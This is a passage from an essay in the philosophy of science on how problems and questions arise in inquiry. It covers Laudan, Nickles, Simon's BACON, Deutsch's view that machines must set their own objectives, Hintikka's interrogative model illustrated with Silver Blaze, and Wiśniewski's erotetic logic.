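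Scientists could use the same freedom to defend any theory, however bad, indefinitely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that Lakatos guarded against this by asking whether a programme is progressive, meaning that its successive theories predict new facts and some of the predictions come true. Edmond Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which reappeared after his death. A programme is degenerating if its supporters only explain away what has already happened. But Lakatos allowed that a degenerating programme might recover, and Paul Feyerabend asked why its supporters should not then always wait a little longer. Lakatos had no rule for when to stop. His heuristics explain how a programme supplies questions to scientists already committed to it, but not who should commit to it or for how long.

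### Laudan on which problems count

In *Progress and its Problems* (1977), the American philosopher Larry Laudan argued that science aims to solve problems, and that a theory can represent progress without being true or even probable. He proposed assessing a theory by adding up the empirical problems it solves and subtracting the anomalies and conceptual problems it generates, weighting each by its importance.

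For Laudan, an empirical problem is anything about the natural world that strikes people as odd or in need of explanation. It need not concern a real fact. Early members of the Royal Society believed sailors' reports of sea serpents and wanted to explain how the creatures behaved, and Laudan counts this as an empirical problem. A conceptual problem is a fault within a theory, such as an inconsistency, or a conflict between the theory and something people have reason to believe. For instance, Newton's gravity seemed to act across empty space, but many of his contemporaries thought that bodies could affect each other only by contact.

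The weights change over time. On Laudan's account, an unsolved problem hardly counts against a theory until a rival theory solves it, so Mercury's orbit became a serious anomaly for Newton's theory only in 1915. This fits what astronomers did. A problem also gains weight if scientists come to regard it as typical of many others, and loses weight if they begin to doubt the reported facts, as happened with the sea serpents. Laudan wanted only intellectual reasons to affect the weights, though he knew that money and social pressure also direct research. (How a society should choose its research topics is a separate dispute.)

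He also distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. Scientists should accept the theories with the best overall record of solving problems so far, but they may reasonably work on a newer approach that is solving problems faster, even if its overall record is worse.

The arithmetic is hard to do because there is no agreed way to count problems. The health officer could count one problem, why people are falling ill, or she could count forty. The weights also depend partly on which theories scientists already hold, so two rival schools could each score higher by their own count. Laudan's account is more convincing as a list of what makes a problem matter to scientists than as a measure of progress. His idea of a problem is also very different from Popper's, since for Laudan something is not a problem until someone finds it odd.

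### A problem as constraints and a demand

Thomas Nickles offered a way to combine the two views. In *Scientific Problems and Constraints* (1978), he asked how far a problem can be identified with the constraints on its solution, using the example of the blackbody problem, which occupied physicists from 1859 to 1900. He later answered that a problem consists of the constraints on its solution plus the demand that someone find a solution.

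The blackbody problem began when Gustav Kirchhoff showed that the radiation inside a closed, evenly heated cavity does not depend on what the walls are made of. Its intensity at each frequency ν depends only on ν and the temperature T. There had to be a single function ρ(ν, T) that described it, and physicists wanted to know what it was. Over the next forty years they learned more about what it had to be like. The total energy had to rise with the fourth power of the temperature. In 1893 Wilhelm Wien showed that the function must have the form ν³ f(ν/T), so that only f, which depends on a single quantity, remained to be found. Experiments in 1900 showed that at low frequencies the intensity rises in proportion to the temperature. Max Planck then found a formula that met all these constraints,

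ρ(ν, T) = aν³ / (e^(bν/T) − 1),

where a and b are constants. It has the form that Wien required, and the fourth-power rule follows from that form. When ν/T is small, e^(bν/T) − 1 is close to bν/T, so the whole expression is close to (a/b)ν²T, which is proportional to T.

This also helps answer Meno's challenge to Socrates. The physicists could look for the function without already knowing it, because they knew enough about it to recognise it. They could also be wrong about a constraint. To derive the formula from more basic principles, physicists eventually had to give up the assumption that matter can absorb and emit energy in any amount, however small.

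Nickles's definition divides Popper's objective problems into two parts, the constraints on a solution and the demand for one. The constraints, such as facts about how radiation behaves or what follows from a theory, hold whether or not anyone is interested in them, but the demand has to come from someone. The problem about primes with four sevens has constraints, but almost nobody demands the answer.

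### Whether discovery has a logic

Popper thought that logic could not help anyone come up with a formula like Planck's, because there is "no such thing as a logical method of having new ideas". He held that logic applies only once someone has proposed a theory, and that how the idea occurred to them is a matter for psychologists.

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, replied in a 1973 paper, "Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?" He took discovering a law to mean discovering a pattern in data. For example, someone could find the pattern in the letters A B M C D M E F M by trying every possible rule until one fits, or by first looking for letters that repeat at regular intervals and letters that follow one another in the alphabet. Both procedures can succeed, but the second usually takes much less searching, so it is better for anyone who wants to find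 such patterns. Simon could compare the two without settling whether the pattern will continue.

Simon and his colleagues later built programs that searched this way. One of them, BACON, looked for quantities that stay constant. If two quantities rose together, it tried dividing one by the other, and if one rose as the other fell, it tried multiplying them. The planets' distances from the Sun (D) and orbital periods (P) show how this works. The figures below give D in multiples of the Earth's distance and P in years.

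| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

Across the planets, distance from the sun (D) and orbital period (P) rise together, so the program divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those and gets D³/P². This value is the same for every planet, which is Kepler's third law. People can find the law in a similar way. Simon (1995), in *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?*, reports that four of fourteen college students rediscovered it when researchers gave them the numbers without saying what they represented.

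Popper could accept all of this and still deny that it is logic, since no rule of inference leads from the data to the law. But he had no good reason to exclude it from the study of method. His own rules for testing are conventions that serve an aim, and Simon's advice on searching has the same form. (Jaakko Hintikka answered the denial in another way, by treating discovery as a matter of strategy in a game of questions.)

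BACON did not choose what to work on, however. Its makers gave it the distances and the periods, and Kepler had long ago settled that these were worth comparing. Simon thought that people find problems by ordinary searching too, often while working on something else. *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (Simon 1987) gives an example from his own career. In 1935, as a student, he studied how Milwaukee divided money between maintaining its playgrounds and paying activity leaders, a topic relevant to his professor's research. Economics had taught him to expect that officials would compare what an extra dollar would achieve in each use. Nobody did, and he could not see how they would have. So he began to ask how people decide when they cannot work out the best choice, and fifty-two years later he was still working on the smaller problems that this question generated.

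### Deutsch on machines that choose their own problems

The physicist David Deutsch, who follows Popper, thinks a machine could not do scientific work if other people fixed its objectives. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch 2019) is about artificial general intelligence, by which he means a machine that can create explanations as people do. He argues that new explanations come from guessing and criticising the guesses. In his view, Bayesian updating can adjust a set of guesses or choose among them, but it cannot add a new one. He also holds that no criterion of truth could serve as a fixed target for the search, and that objectives are themselves ideas, which thinkers create and improve as they go.

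Deutsch contrasts this with chess programs, which engineers have improved by confining them ever more narrowly to moves that lead towards checkmate. A machine that could really think would also be able to play for the most interesting position, invent another game or refuse to play. Deutsch concludes that such a machine's methods, criteria and objectives would have to be its own, and that its makers would have to stop training it to meet a testable target.

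The history of Mercury supports part of this. A machine that could only search for Vulcan would have kept searching, when astronomers needed to ask a different question. Any inquirer who gets from P1 to P2 must be able to replace her original question.

If problems are objective, as Popper held, then who chose a problem should not matter to its solution. Einstein worked on the same problem about Mercury's orbit that Le Verrier had found. Simon's lifelong problem grew out of someone else's project. A machine could likewise take its main question from its makers and still have to invent the theories and auxiliary questions needed to answer it.

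Deutsch could reply that restating a problem changes what counts as success, so no objective would stay fixed. That is true of narrow objectives, such as finding Vulcan, but much less true of broad ones. Lakatos suggests that science as a whole is one huge research programme whose supreme rule is to devise conjectures with more empirical content than their predecessors. A scientist could follow this rule all her life while changing her problems as often as she liked. The rule is open to criticism, like any other idea, but that does not mean every inquirer must be able to abandon it.

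A machine would still need a reason to work on Mercury rather than on primes with four sevens, and Popper's World 3 does not provide one. Deutsch's argument shows that the machine must be free to revise its questions, but someone else could give it the reason to start on them.

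## Inquiry as a game of questions put to nature

The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka disagreed with Popper's view that logic could help people test an idea but not find one. In the early 1980s he and the philosopher Merrill Hintikka began to develop the interrogative model of inquiry, in which an inquirer finds things out by combining logical inferences with questions. They drew on the example of Sherlock Holmes, who calls his conclusions deductions even though they contain information he did not have at the start.

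Kant anticipated this idea when he wrote that reason should question nature like a judge who makes witnesses answer, not like a pupil who listens to whatever the teacher says. Marion (2018), in *Le modèle interrogatif de l'enquête de Hintikka*, finds a closer precedent in R. G. Collingwood, a philosopher and archaeologist who said his archaeological work had shown him how heavily knowledge depends on questioning. But Collingwood rejected modern logic and never worked out a formal theory.

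Hintikka, in *Socratic Epistemology*, traces deductive logic to the questioning contests of Plato's Academy. Aristotle wanted to win them, and noticed that he could predict some of his opponents' answers because they followed from earlier ones. He founded logic by studying these predictable answers. On this view, drawing an inference is like asking a question that one can answer oneself.

### The rules

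The game has two players, the Inquirer and Nature. "Nature" stands for any source of answers, such as a laboratory, a witness or the Inquirer's own memory. The Inquirer starts from a set of premises, T, and tries to establish a conclusion, C. Hintikka and Harris (1988) describe the simplest version in *On the Logic of Interrogative Inquiry*. In it, the Inquirer can draw a consequence from what she already has (a deductive move) or put a question to Nature (an interrogative move). If Nature answers, she adds the answer to her premises.

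The Inquirer may ask a question only once she has established its presupposition, so the health officer cannot ask which well made people ill until she has established that one of them did. Once the Inquirer has established "A or B", she may ask which of the two is true, and once she has established "someone did it", she may ask who. A yes-or-no question presupposes only "A or not A", which is true whatever A is, so the rules allow her to ask one at any time.

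She may not simply put the main question to Nature. Mutanen, in *The Interrogative Model of Inquiry as a Logic of Scientific Reasoning*, calls this begging the question, and regards it as a mistake in questioning rather than in logic. If Nature answered every question, the Inquirer would need no premises and could just look up whether C was true. If she asked nothing, she would be doing ordinary deduction. Inquiry lies between the two, and logicians write it as

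M : T ⊢ C,

which means that the Inquirer can establish C from T with the help of answers about M, the situation she is asking about.

The Hintikkas kept track of the game with a tableau, a method of proof devised by the Dutch logician Evert Beth. The Inquirer supposes that C is false and works out what else would have to be true. She has to consider each case separately when she meets an "or", and when she meets a "someone" she has to introduce a dummy name for a person she knows nothing else about. A case closes when it contains a contradiction, and she has established C once every case has closed. Nature's answers reduce her work by settling which case she needs to consider or by replacing a dummy name with a real one.

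### The dog in the night

One of the Hintikkas' favourite examples was Arthur Conan Doyle's story *Silver Blaze*. A racehorse disappears from its stable one night, and its trainer, John Straker, is found dead. Inspector Gregory arrests Fitzroy Simpson, a gambler in debt whom a stable lad had driven away from the stable with a watchdog that evening.

Genot and Gulz (2016), in *The Interrogative Model of Inquiry and Inquiry Learning*, contrast the two detectives' questions. Gregory asks whether Simpson had a motive, an opportunity and a weapon, and whether anything places him at the scene, as the police would ask about any suspect. The answer is yes each time. Simpson owns a weighted stick, and his scarf lay near the body. But these answers do not establish that Simpson is guilty. Even if every murderer meets these four conditions, as Gregory accepts, an innocent person could also meet them.

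Holmes asks about the dog and learns from Gregory that it did nothing in the night. His argument can be written as a short game in which *t* is a dummy name for the thief.

| Step | Move | What Holmes gains |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Premises | Someone, *t*, took the horse, and there was a trained watchdog in the stable |
| 1 | Asks Gregory whether the dog barked at *t* | It did not |
| 2 | Asks his own memory whether trained watchdogs keep quiet only for people they know well | They do |
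| 3 | Deduces from steps 1 and 2 | The dog knew *t* well |
| 4 | Asks his memory whether the dog knew Simpson well | It did not, since the lad had to drive Simpson off with it |
| 5 | Deduces from steps 3 and 4 | *t* was not Simpson |

In the last step, Holmes supposes that *t* was Simpson. The dog would then have known Simpson well (step 3) and not known him well (step 4), so the case closes. If Gregory had been unable to say whether the dog barked, Holmes would also have had to consider the case in which it did. Nothing in that case rules Simpson out, so it would have stayed open.

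Holmes then looks for someone the dog knew. One stable lad had been drugged and the other two were asleep in the loft, which leaves Straker, the trainer. He had taken the horse out to lame it before a race, and died in the attempt. Holmes began by asking who stole the horse and killed its trainer, which presupposes that one person did both. He has to give up this main question before he can solve the case.

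### Legal moves and good moves

Hintikka distinguishes the definitory rules of a game, which define the legal moves, from its strategic rules, which help a player win. Someone can know how every chess piece moves and still play badly. Hintikka thinks that the rules of inference in logic textbooks are all definitory. They determine which conclusions you may draw from twenty-one premises, but not which are worth drawing. Holmes follows the same definitory rules as Gregory when he asks questions, but he chooses better questions.

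The quality of a move, unlike its legality, depends on what the Inquirer wants to establish, since Nature has no aims in the game. In *An Inquisitive Formalization of Interrogative Inquiry*, Hamami replaces the game with a protocol in which the answerer's information completely determines the answer to each question, so there no longer appears to be a second player with aims.

In 1983 the Hintikkas gave some of the moves a price:

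- A who-, what- or where-question costs one unit for each layer of quantifiers in it, which are expressions such as "some" and "every". "Who took the horse?" has one layer, and "Who knows every dog?" has two.
- Defining a new term, which this version also allowed as a move, costs one unit for each layer of quantifiers in the definition.
- A deduction that introduces a dummy name costs one unit.

A yes-or-no question has no cost of its own, but if Nature does not answer it, the Inquirer may have to work through two cases, with whatever costs they bring. Holmes's game costs him one unit, for the name *t*. The costs represent mental effort, since each extra name or case is one more thing to remember. They do not include the burden a question puts on other people. For example, closing a well to see whether people stop falling ill would count as a single yes-or-no question, even if two hundred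 households then had to carry water.

### Three theorems

In the 1990s, Hintikka worked with Ilpo Halonen and Arto Mutanen on a more formal version of the model, and they proved several theorems about it.

According to the Deduction Theorem, answers work as extra premises. If the Inquirer can establish C from T by asking questions, then C follows by ordinary deduction from T together with the answers. The converse also holds, provided that she can think of the questions that would get her those answers. The proof is easy to see in Holmes's game, where crossing out his questions and keeping the answers leaves an ordinary deduction. So an inquirer who learns something new does not need a special logic for going beyond her evidence, because, as Mutanen stresses, the new information comes from the answers.

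According to the Yes-No Theorem, whatever the Inquirer can establish, she can establish with yes-or-no questions alone. If she asked "Who?" and Nature answered "Straker", she could have asked "Was it Straker?" and got a yes. Other kinds of question are still useful, because she would have had to know to ask about Straker, and she learned that only from the answer to "Who?"

Suppose the officer wants to know which of a thousand townspeople fell ill first. A doctor with good records can tell her in one answer. With yes-or-no questions, she may need 999 if she goes through the names one at a time, or about ten if she keeps halving the list. The theorem guarantees only that a single yes-or-no question, about the right person, would have been enough. She can use it to rewrite a finished inquiry, but it doesn't help her during one. Socrates can lead people to a conclusion with yes-or-no questions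 because he already knows where the argument is going.

According to the Strategy Theorem, the best answerable who-, what- or where-question to ask next matches the best deductive step to take next. Suppose the officer knows that someone fell ill first, that someone sold the town its grain, and that whoever fell ill first caught the disease at the place where they had eaten the day before. A logician deducing the source from these premises would start by giving the first patient a dummy name, because another premise links that person to the source. Naming the grain seller would not help the deduction. For the same reason, the officer should ask who fell ill first before she asks who sold the grain.

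This works because a short proof introduces few names and has few cases. The statements that require a logician to introduce names or split cases are the same ones that let an Inquirer ask who or which. In both activities, the skill is in choosing which of these statements to use first.

### Whether asking is the same skill as deducing

Hintikka concludes that "Sherlock Holmes was right" and that, strategically, all good reasoning consists of deductions, at least when every answer is known to be true. Genot and Gulz's slogan for this is that "deductive skills carry over to interrogative skills". If so, anyone good at working out what follows from given premises should also be good at deciding what to ask.

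But the theorem applies only to answerable questions, and skill at deduction does not tell anyone which questions are answerable. The officer has to know that the doctor keeps records and that the laboratory can detect the disease in water. She also has to choose her question before she has the answer, so she has to guess what each possible answer would let her prove, whereas a logician chooses among premises already given.

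A more serious difficulty comes from the Hintikkas' own favourite example. Holmes's question about the dog is a yes-or-no question, so it presupposes that the dog either barked or did not. That presupposition follows from any premises, including Gregory's. Genot and Gulz therefore say that the Strategy Theorem covers Holmes's reasoning only "vacuously". The theorem does not explain why Holmes thought of the question and Gregory did not.

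Hintikka's defenders could reply that logicians face the same difficulty. Logicians often shorten a proof by first proving a lemma, an intermediate result that the premises do not suggest, and there is no recipe for finding good lemmas either. In a tableau, introducing a lemma is the same move as introducing a yes-or-no question. But a logician who cannot think of a lemma can always find a longer proof without it, while an inquirer who does not think of the right yes-or-no question may never get the answer she needs, however long she deduces.

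Some yes-or-no questions are easier to find than others. If the officer knows that contaminated water would mean the well is the source, her premises already contain the question she needs to ask, which is whether the water is contaminated. If she knows only that the water is contaminated, she has to ask whether that would mean the well is the source. None of her premises contains that question, but a computer could find it by trying every combination of their terms. If Gregory's premises did not mention barking, however, recombining their terms would not have given him the question about the dog. Skill in deducing is therefore a large part of skill in asking, because it lets people see how useful an answer would be, but it does not supply all the questions.

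### True answers and fixed conclusions

The Strategy Theorem belongs to what Hintikka calls pure discovery, in which the Inquirer can treat every answer as true. Mutanen admits this is unrealistic. Hintikka and Harris allow a variant in which Nature may give a false answer to an answerable question if no true answer is available. Hintikka's own remedy is to let the Inquirer bracket a doubtful answer, setting it aside along with everything that depends on it. She can bring it back if further inquiry supports it.

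Deciding when to bracket something is a strategic problem that the theorem does not solve. Gregory, for instance, could bracket the assumption that the dog was well trained and go on suspecting Simpson. Mutanen (2015), in *Hintikka's Interrogative Model and a Logic of Discovery and Justification*, explains how further questions can help. If a second laboratory independently gets the same result from the officer's water, she has more reason to trust the first laboratory. If door-to-door visits lead her to the same conclusion, she has support for it that does not depend on laboratories.

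The Inquirer's goal is also fixed in advance. She is trying to prove a given conclusion C, or to find out whether C or its denial is true. When Holmes gives up the idea that one person was both thief and killer, he in effect begins a new game. The rules help an inquirer pursue a given goal, but they do not cover when to abandon it or which game to play next.

Even with true answers and a fixed conclusion, no general procedure can find the best strategy. The model uses first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some". In this logic, a systematic search will eventually find a proof of any conclusion that follows from the premises, but it may run forever if the conclusion does not follow, and no method can determine in every case whether it will. To identify the best strategy, the Inquirer would sometimes have to know that a rival strategy would never finish.

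Mutanen accepts that there is no mechanical way of making discoveries, and thinks it was unreasonable to hope for one. Logicians have no mechanical way of finding the best proofs either, but they can still tell a good proof from a clumsy one. This is a fair answer to Popper if a logic of discovery only has to provide standards for comparing ways of searching, but it does not tell anyone how to think of a new question, such as the one about the dog. (Andrzej Wiśniewski has studied a different matter, when a question itself follows from what someone already accepts.)

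### Memory and attention

By the time of *Socratic Epistemology*, Hintikka thought that most of his philosophical conclusions did not need explicit game theory. The formal version from the 1990s had already dropped the prices and no longer mentioned the range of attention, the set of yes-or-no questions an Inquirer can consider at a given moment. Emmanuel Genot has criticised these changes. In Marion's summary, Genot argues that the later work clarified the model's logical structure at the expense of its account of how people think.

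Genot does not think losing the prices matters much. To use them as game theorists usually do, the Inquirer would have to compare all her strategies, including some that never end. A simple preference for short proofs serves most of the same purposes. The range of attention is harder to drop, because the theorems still depend on it. They assume that the Inquirer recognises a presupposition when she reaches one and can raise whatever yes-or-no questions she needs. If everyone could raise every such question, Gregory would have had the same options as Holmes, and the model could not represent the difference between them.

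Genot looks to memory to explain this difference, since listing the questions each man can consider would only record it. The stable and the night visitor remind Holmes of what he knows about watchdogs, and the odd little knife found on Straker reminds him how people cripple racehorses. Such associations may come more easily when attention wanders, and Conan Doyle has Holmes daydream in the middle of the case.

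Genot would compare ways of searching memory by how quickly they lead to a solution, as Simon compared ways of searching data. That is right in principle, but judging how well Holmes searched would require a detailed account of what he remembered and how his memory was organised.

The range of attention also matters in schools. Kai Hakkarainen and Matti Sintonen studied elementary-school pupils who investigated broad questions, such as how to explain gravity, by posing smaller questions of their own. They recommended Hintikka's model as a basis for teaching. Genot and Gulz agree that the pupils were inquiring in Hintikka's sense, but argue that teachers could not guarantee what the pupils would learn, since they might never think of a question they needed. A teacher can ensure that the class reaches the intended answer by supplying the missing questions, but then the pupils no longer choose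 what to ask.

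## How questions follow from what is already known

In Hintikka's games, an inquirer could ask a question once she had established its presupposition, but she drew inferences only from statements to other statements. Andrzej Wiśniewski, a logician in Poznań, wanted to explain how an inquirer arrives at the question itself. From the late 1980s he developed inferential erotetic logic ("erotetic" comes from a Greek word for "question"), in which questions can be both premises and conclusions of inferences.

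People do infer questions from what they already know. David Hitchcock, in *Arguing for Questions*, notes that anyone can find examples by searching the web for phrases such as "so why" and "how then". Wiśniewski (2017), in *An Introduction to Erotetic Search Scenarios*, suggests putting "so the question arises" before the question as a first test of such an inference. If the health officer knows that her forty patients caught the disease from either the well or the grain, it sounds right to add "so the question arises: was it the well or the grain?" but wrong to add "so the question arises: is the mayor married?"

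### Questions that arise from statements

Wiśniewski (2001), in *Questions and Inferences*, calls the relation between statements and a question that arises from them evocation. A set of statements X evokes a question Q if and only if it meets two conditions:

- Soundness: if all the statements in X are true, at least one direct answer to Q must be true.
- Openness: no direct answer to Q follows from X.

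"It was the well or the grain" evokes "Was it the well or the grain?" but not "Was it the grain or the milk?", because both answers to the second question might be false. If the officer then learns that the grain was clean, she can deduce that it was the well, and her knowledge no longer evokes her original question. A valid deduction, by contrast, stays valid whatever premises one adds. Jared Millson's *A Cut-Free Sequent Calculus for Defeasible Erotetic Inferences* (2018) presents a proof system for inferences that lead to questions and can be defeated by new information.

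The soundness condition is stricter than Hintikka's rule about presuppositions, which lets the officer ask who fell ill first once she knows that someone did. In Wiśniewski's formal language, a direct answer to "Who?" must give a name, and the language might have no name for the first patient. So the officer's knowledge evokes the question only if she also knows, for example, that the first patient was one of the people on her list.

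Willard-Kyle, Millson and Whitcomb, in *Evoked Questions and Inquiring Attitudes*, argue that it is rational to wonder about a question only if one's background information evokes it. This explains what is wrong with wondering "What colour is your grey jacket?" You have to know that there is a grey jacket for the question to be sound, but knowing this already answers it. They are right not to call evocation sufficient for rational wondering, because far too many questions meet this condition.

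Suppose the officer has no idea whether the mayor is married. One of the two direct answers must be true whatever else she knows, so the question is sound. She can deduce neither answer, so it is also open. Her knowledge about the well and the grain therefore evokes "Is the mayor married?", even though the inference sounded wrong. The same goes for every other statement that she can neither prove nor refute from what she knows, so she probably couldn't take up every question her knowledge evokes and still get to the well.

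Wiśniewski also defines a stricter relation, generation, which holds only if the question would not have been sound without the statements. This excludes the question about the mayor, but it also excludes "Is the well the source?", since one answer to that must be true in any case. It also still allows questions that nobody investigating an outbreak needs to ask. If the officer knows that the grain came by river, for example, her knowledge generates the question "Which is true: that the grain came by river and the mayor is married, or that the grain came by river and he is unmarried?"

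We could instead look at which alternatives a statement itself offers. In inquisitive semantics, a theory on which sentences can raise issues as well as give information, "It was the well or the grain" offers two possibilities. In *Inferential erotetic logic meets inquisitive semantics*, Wiśniewski and Leszczyńska-Jasion (2015) proved that such a statement always evokes a question whose direct answers express exactly those possibilities. (The basic form of inquisitive semantics does not allow for questions with no true answer, but Wiśniewski's logic does; see the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Questions*.) The evoked question includes the well and the grain and leaves out the mayor's marriage. But the officer also knows that the baker is either at home or at the market, and that statement evokes a question in the same way. So evocation needs no main question and no inquirer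 with a goal, but by itself it gives her no reason to ask about the well rather than the baker.

### Questions that arise from other questions

When a person already has a question, she can use it as a premise. Wiśniewski calls the relation between her question and a new one erotetic implication. A question Q implies a question Q₁ on the basis of a set of statements X if and only if

- for each direct answer to Q, if it is true and so is everything in X, then at least one direct answer to Q₁ must be true; and
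- for each direct answer to Q₁, if it is true and so is everything in X, then the truth must lie among some, but not all, of the direct answers to Q.

If the old question is sound, so is the new one, and every answer to the new question narrows down the old one. In one of his examples, someone wants to know whether Andrew left for Paris, London or Moscow. She knows that he left either in the morning, for Paris or London, or in the evening, for Moscow. Her question therefore implies "Did he leave in the morning or in the evening?" The answer "in the evening" would tell her where he went, and "in the morning" would rule out Moscow. If the choice were between Chicago and New York, "Did he leave for the US?" would not follow, because "yes" would rule out neither city.

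*Varieties of Erotetic Implication* (Wiśniewski 2012) distinguishes narrowing down the possible answers to a question from merely ruling one out. Suppose an officer investigating an illness asks whether it came from the well or the grain, then asks whether it came from the well. A "no" rules out the well but does not show that the grain was the source, since it might have been the milk. The first question implies the second only if she also has the premise that the illness came from the well or the grain.

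### The well, step by step

The officer can now derive her two auxiliary questions about the well, as in Wiśniewski's simplest worked example. Let p stand for "the well is the source", q for "the sick drank from it" and r for "its water carries the bacterium". Her premise is that p is true if and only if q and r are both true, and her main question is whether p is true.

She can first infer the question "Are q and r both true?" Given her premise, a "yes" would mean that the well is the source and a "no" that it is not. She cannot infer "Is q true?" directly from this question, because implication requires every answer to narrow the question down, and only a "no" would do so. If the sick did not drink from the well, then q and r are not both true. If they did drink from it, q and r might or might not both be true, so her question would be exactly as open as before.

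She needs the intermediate question "Which of the four combinations of truth values for q and r is correct?" The question "Are q and r both true?" implies this intermediate question, because each combination settles whether both are true. The intermediate question then implies "Is q true?", because either answer rules out two of the four combinations.

| Answer to "Did the sick drink from the well?" | What it leaves of "Are q and r both true?" | What it leaves of "Which combination is true?" |
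|---|---|---|
| Yes (q) | Yes or no | q and r; q without r |
| No (not q) | No | r without q; neither |

In the same way, the question about the four combinations implies "Is r true?" The officer can now make a plan that covers every answer she might get.

```
Is the well the source?                              main question
It is if and only if the sick drank from it
and its water carries the bacterium.                 premise
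Are both of these true?                              not asked
Which of the four combinations is true?              not asked
Did the sick drink from the well?                    asked
├── No:  the well is not the source.
└── Yes: does its water carry the bacterium?         asked
         ├── No:  the well is not the source.
         └── Yes: the well is the source.
```

The officer asks only two of these questions. The other two auxiliary questions are there to make the inferences valid. Wiśniewski considered a looser relation that requires only that at least one answer to the new question help, but he found it too general to match people's sense of which inferences are valid. He does let the officer cross out the unasked questions once the plan is finished, and he notes that the plan is just as reliable without them.

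### What a search scenario guarantees

Wiśniewski calls a plan like this an erotetic search scenario. It is a tree with the main question at the top and a direct answer to that question at the end of every path. Each auxiliary question must follow from an earlier question on the path, together with earlier statements if necessary. Each statement must be a premise, an answer to the question just before it, or a consequence of earlier statements. The tree branches at each question the inquirer is to ask, with one branch for every direct answer, and nowhere else. The premises must not include a direct answer to the main question.

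The main result about search scenarios is the Golden Path Theorem. If the main question is sound and the premises are true, at least one path contains only true statements and sound questions, and it ends in a true answer to the main question. Such a path exists because implication passes soundness down the tree, from the main question to the auxiliary ones. Each question the officer asks therefore has a true direct answer. The tree has a branch for that answer, and whatever she deduces from true statements is also true.

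The theorem does not help if a premise is false. The sick might have drunk contaminated water and still have caught the disease from the grain. The officer would then get two true answers and wrongly blame the well.

The theorem also does not guarantee that she can find out which branch to take. Wiśniewski advises building scenarios from questions that the inquirer has the means to answer, and he shows how to replace a question that she cannot answer directly. If the water carries the bacterium if and only if a sample grows colonies in a dish, she can insert a small scenario that asks about the colonies. She then relies on this equivalence as a premise, in addition to the old one.

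Real tests seldom justify such a premise. The officer's water test can give false positives and false negatives, so a positive result only raises her credence that the well is the source. This does not count as narrowing in Wiśniewski's sense. In *Inquiring Attitudes and Erotetic Logic*, Whitcomb and Millson (2023) suggest that probabilistic relations might usefully replace entailment in the definitions, but they keep to classical entailment.

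Some scenarios settle a question without any answers from outside. One example is the question "Is it true that if the sick drank from the well, they drank from the well or the river?" To reach a "no", the officer would have to learn that they drank from the well and, later on the same path, that they did not. No reliable source could tell her both, so the answer is "yes". Wiśniewski proved that a formula of propositional logic has a proof of this kind if and only if it is a logical truth containing at least one connective, such as "or" or "if".

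### What a main question selects

Implication seems to provide the selection that evocation lacks, but two valid steps can still lead to an irrelevant question. "Is the well the source?" does not directly imply "Is the mayor married?", because neither answer about the mayor would narrow down the question about the well. The officer can still get from one to the other by first inferring the combined question "Is the well the source, and is the mayor married?", which has four possible answers. Each of them would settle whether the well is the source, so this step is valid. The combined question then implies "Is the mayor married?", since either answer about the mayor rules out two of the four possibilities. She used the same kind of intermediate question to get to "Did the sick drink from the well?"

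So a search scenario can include a visit to the mayor and still have a golden path. Inspector Gregory could likewise have moved from "Did Simpson take the horse?" to Holmes's question about whether the dog barked, but he could have moved to any other yes-or-no question in the same way. The logic shows that Gregory could have reached Holmes's question, but it doesn't give him a reason to choose it.

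Whitcomb and Millson ask which questions a person ought to wonder about, given what she already wonders about. They imagine a man who wonders who wrote the *Republic* and knows that the same person wrote the *Meno*, but does not wonder who wrote the *Meno*. They think he is irrational. But if the rule were that he must wonder about every question his own questions imply, anyone who wondered whether it was raining would also have to wonder what all the facts are, and so whether the number of grains of sand is even. Anyone who followed this rule would have to become either an "inquiry-pump" or a dullard who wonders about nothing.

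They therefore prefer a stricter relation, on which every answer to the new question must completely settle the old one. They prove that this relation is transitive, so any question reached through a chain of such steps would still settle the original one, and they conjecture that it avoids the dilemma. It still allows padded questions, such as "Who wrote the *Republic*, and what is the 104th digit in the phone book?" They exclude most of these by requiring that no question with weaker answers would also settle the old one. But the stricter relation also excludes many questions that inquirers need. It excludes the officer's question about who drank from the well, because a "yes" does not settle whether the well is the source. A rule based on this relation would therefore not require her to take up that question, even though it is one of the two in her plan.

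To avoid useless questions, Wiśniewski instead recommends scenarios in which the final answer on each path depends on every other statement on that path. He says that his own example meets this condition, but one of its paths does not. If the sick drank from the well and its water turns out to be clean, the clean water is enough to clear the well, whether or not they drank from it. The officer still had a good reason to ask if they did, since a "no" would have made the water test unnecessary. It would be better to judge a question by the whole tree, and to drop it only if every path would still lead to an answer without it. This test drops the question about the mayor but keeps the one about whether the sick drank from the well.

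Even with this repair, the selection depends on a main question that comes from outside the logic. Whitcomb and Millson's rules have the same limit because they forbid only a combination of attitudes, so the man in their example could satisfy them by losing interest in the *Republic*. Inquisitive epistemic logic, which represents what people wonder as well as what they know, makes this dependence explicit. As Willard-Kyle and colleagues explain, it assigns each person a total question, whose answer would answer all her other questions. They suggest thinking of this question as her overall epistemic goal. The logic takes the total question as given, and she wonders only about things that an answer to it would settle and that she does not already know.

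### People and programs that plan questions

One could object that people are less strict, and are content with a question if one of its possible answers would help. Wiśniewski, in *An Essay on Inferential Erotetic Logic* (2021), replies that experiments and studies of collected texts have found people moving "quite often" to auxiliary questions to which every answer is useful. This is evidence that his definition describes something people do, but not that they do it whenever they could. He also distinguishes posing a question, which a person can do silently, from asking someone else. His rules of inference apply to posing, and he says they do not determine which questions to ask in a given situation.

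Later versions of the theory take more account of the person asking. In *Epistemic Erotetic Search Scenarios* (2018), Paweł Łupkowski and colleagues make the relations between questions depend on what an agent knows, and treat each answer from an outside source as an update to that knowledge. A scenario is then meant to represent all the rational strategies the agent could use to solve her initial problem.

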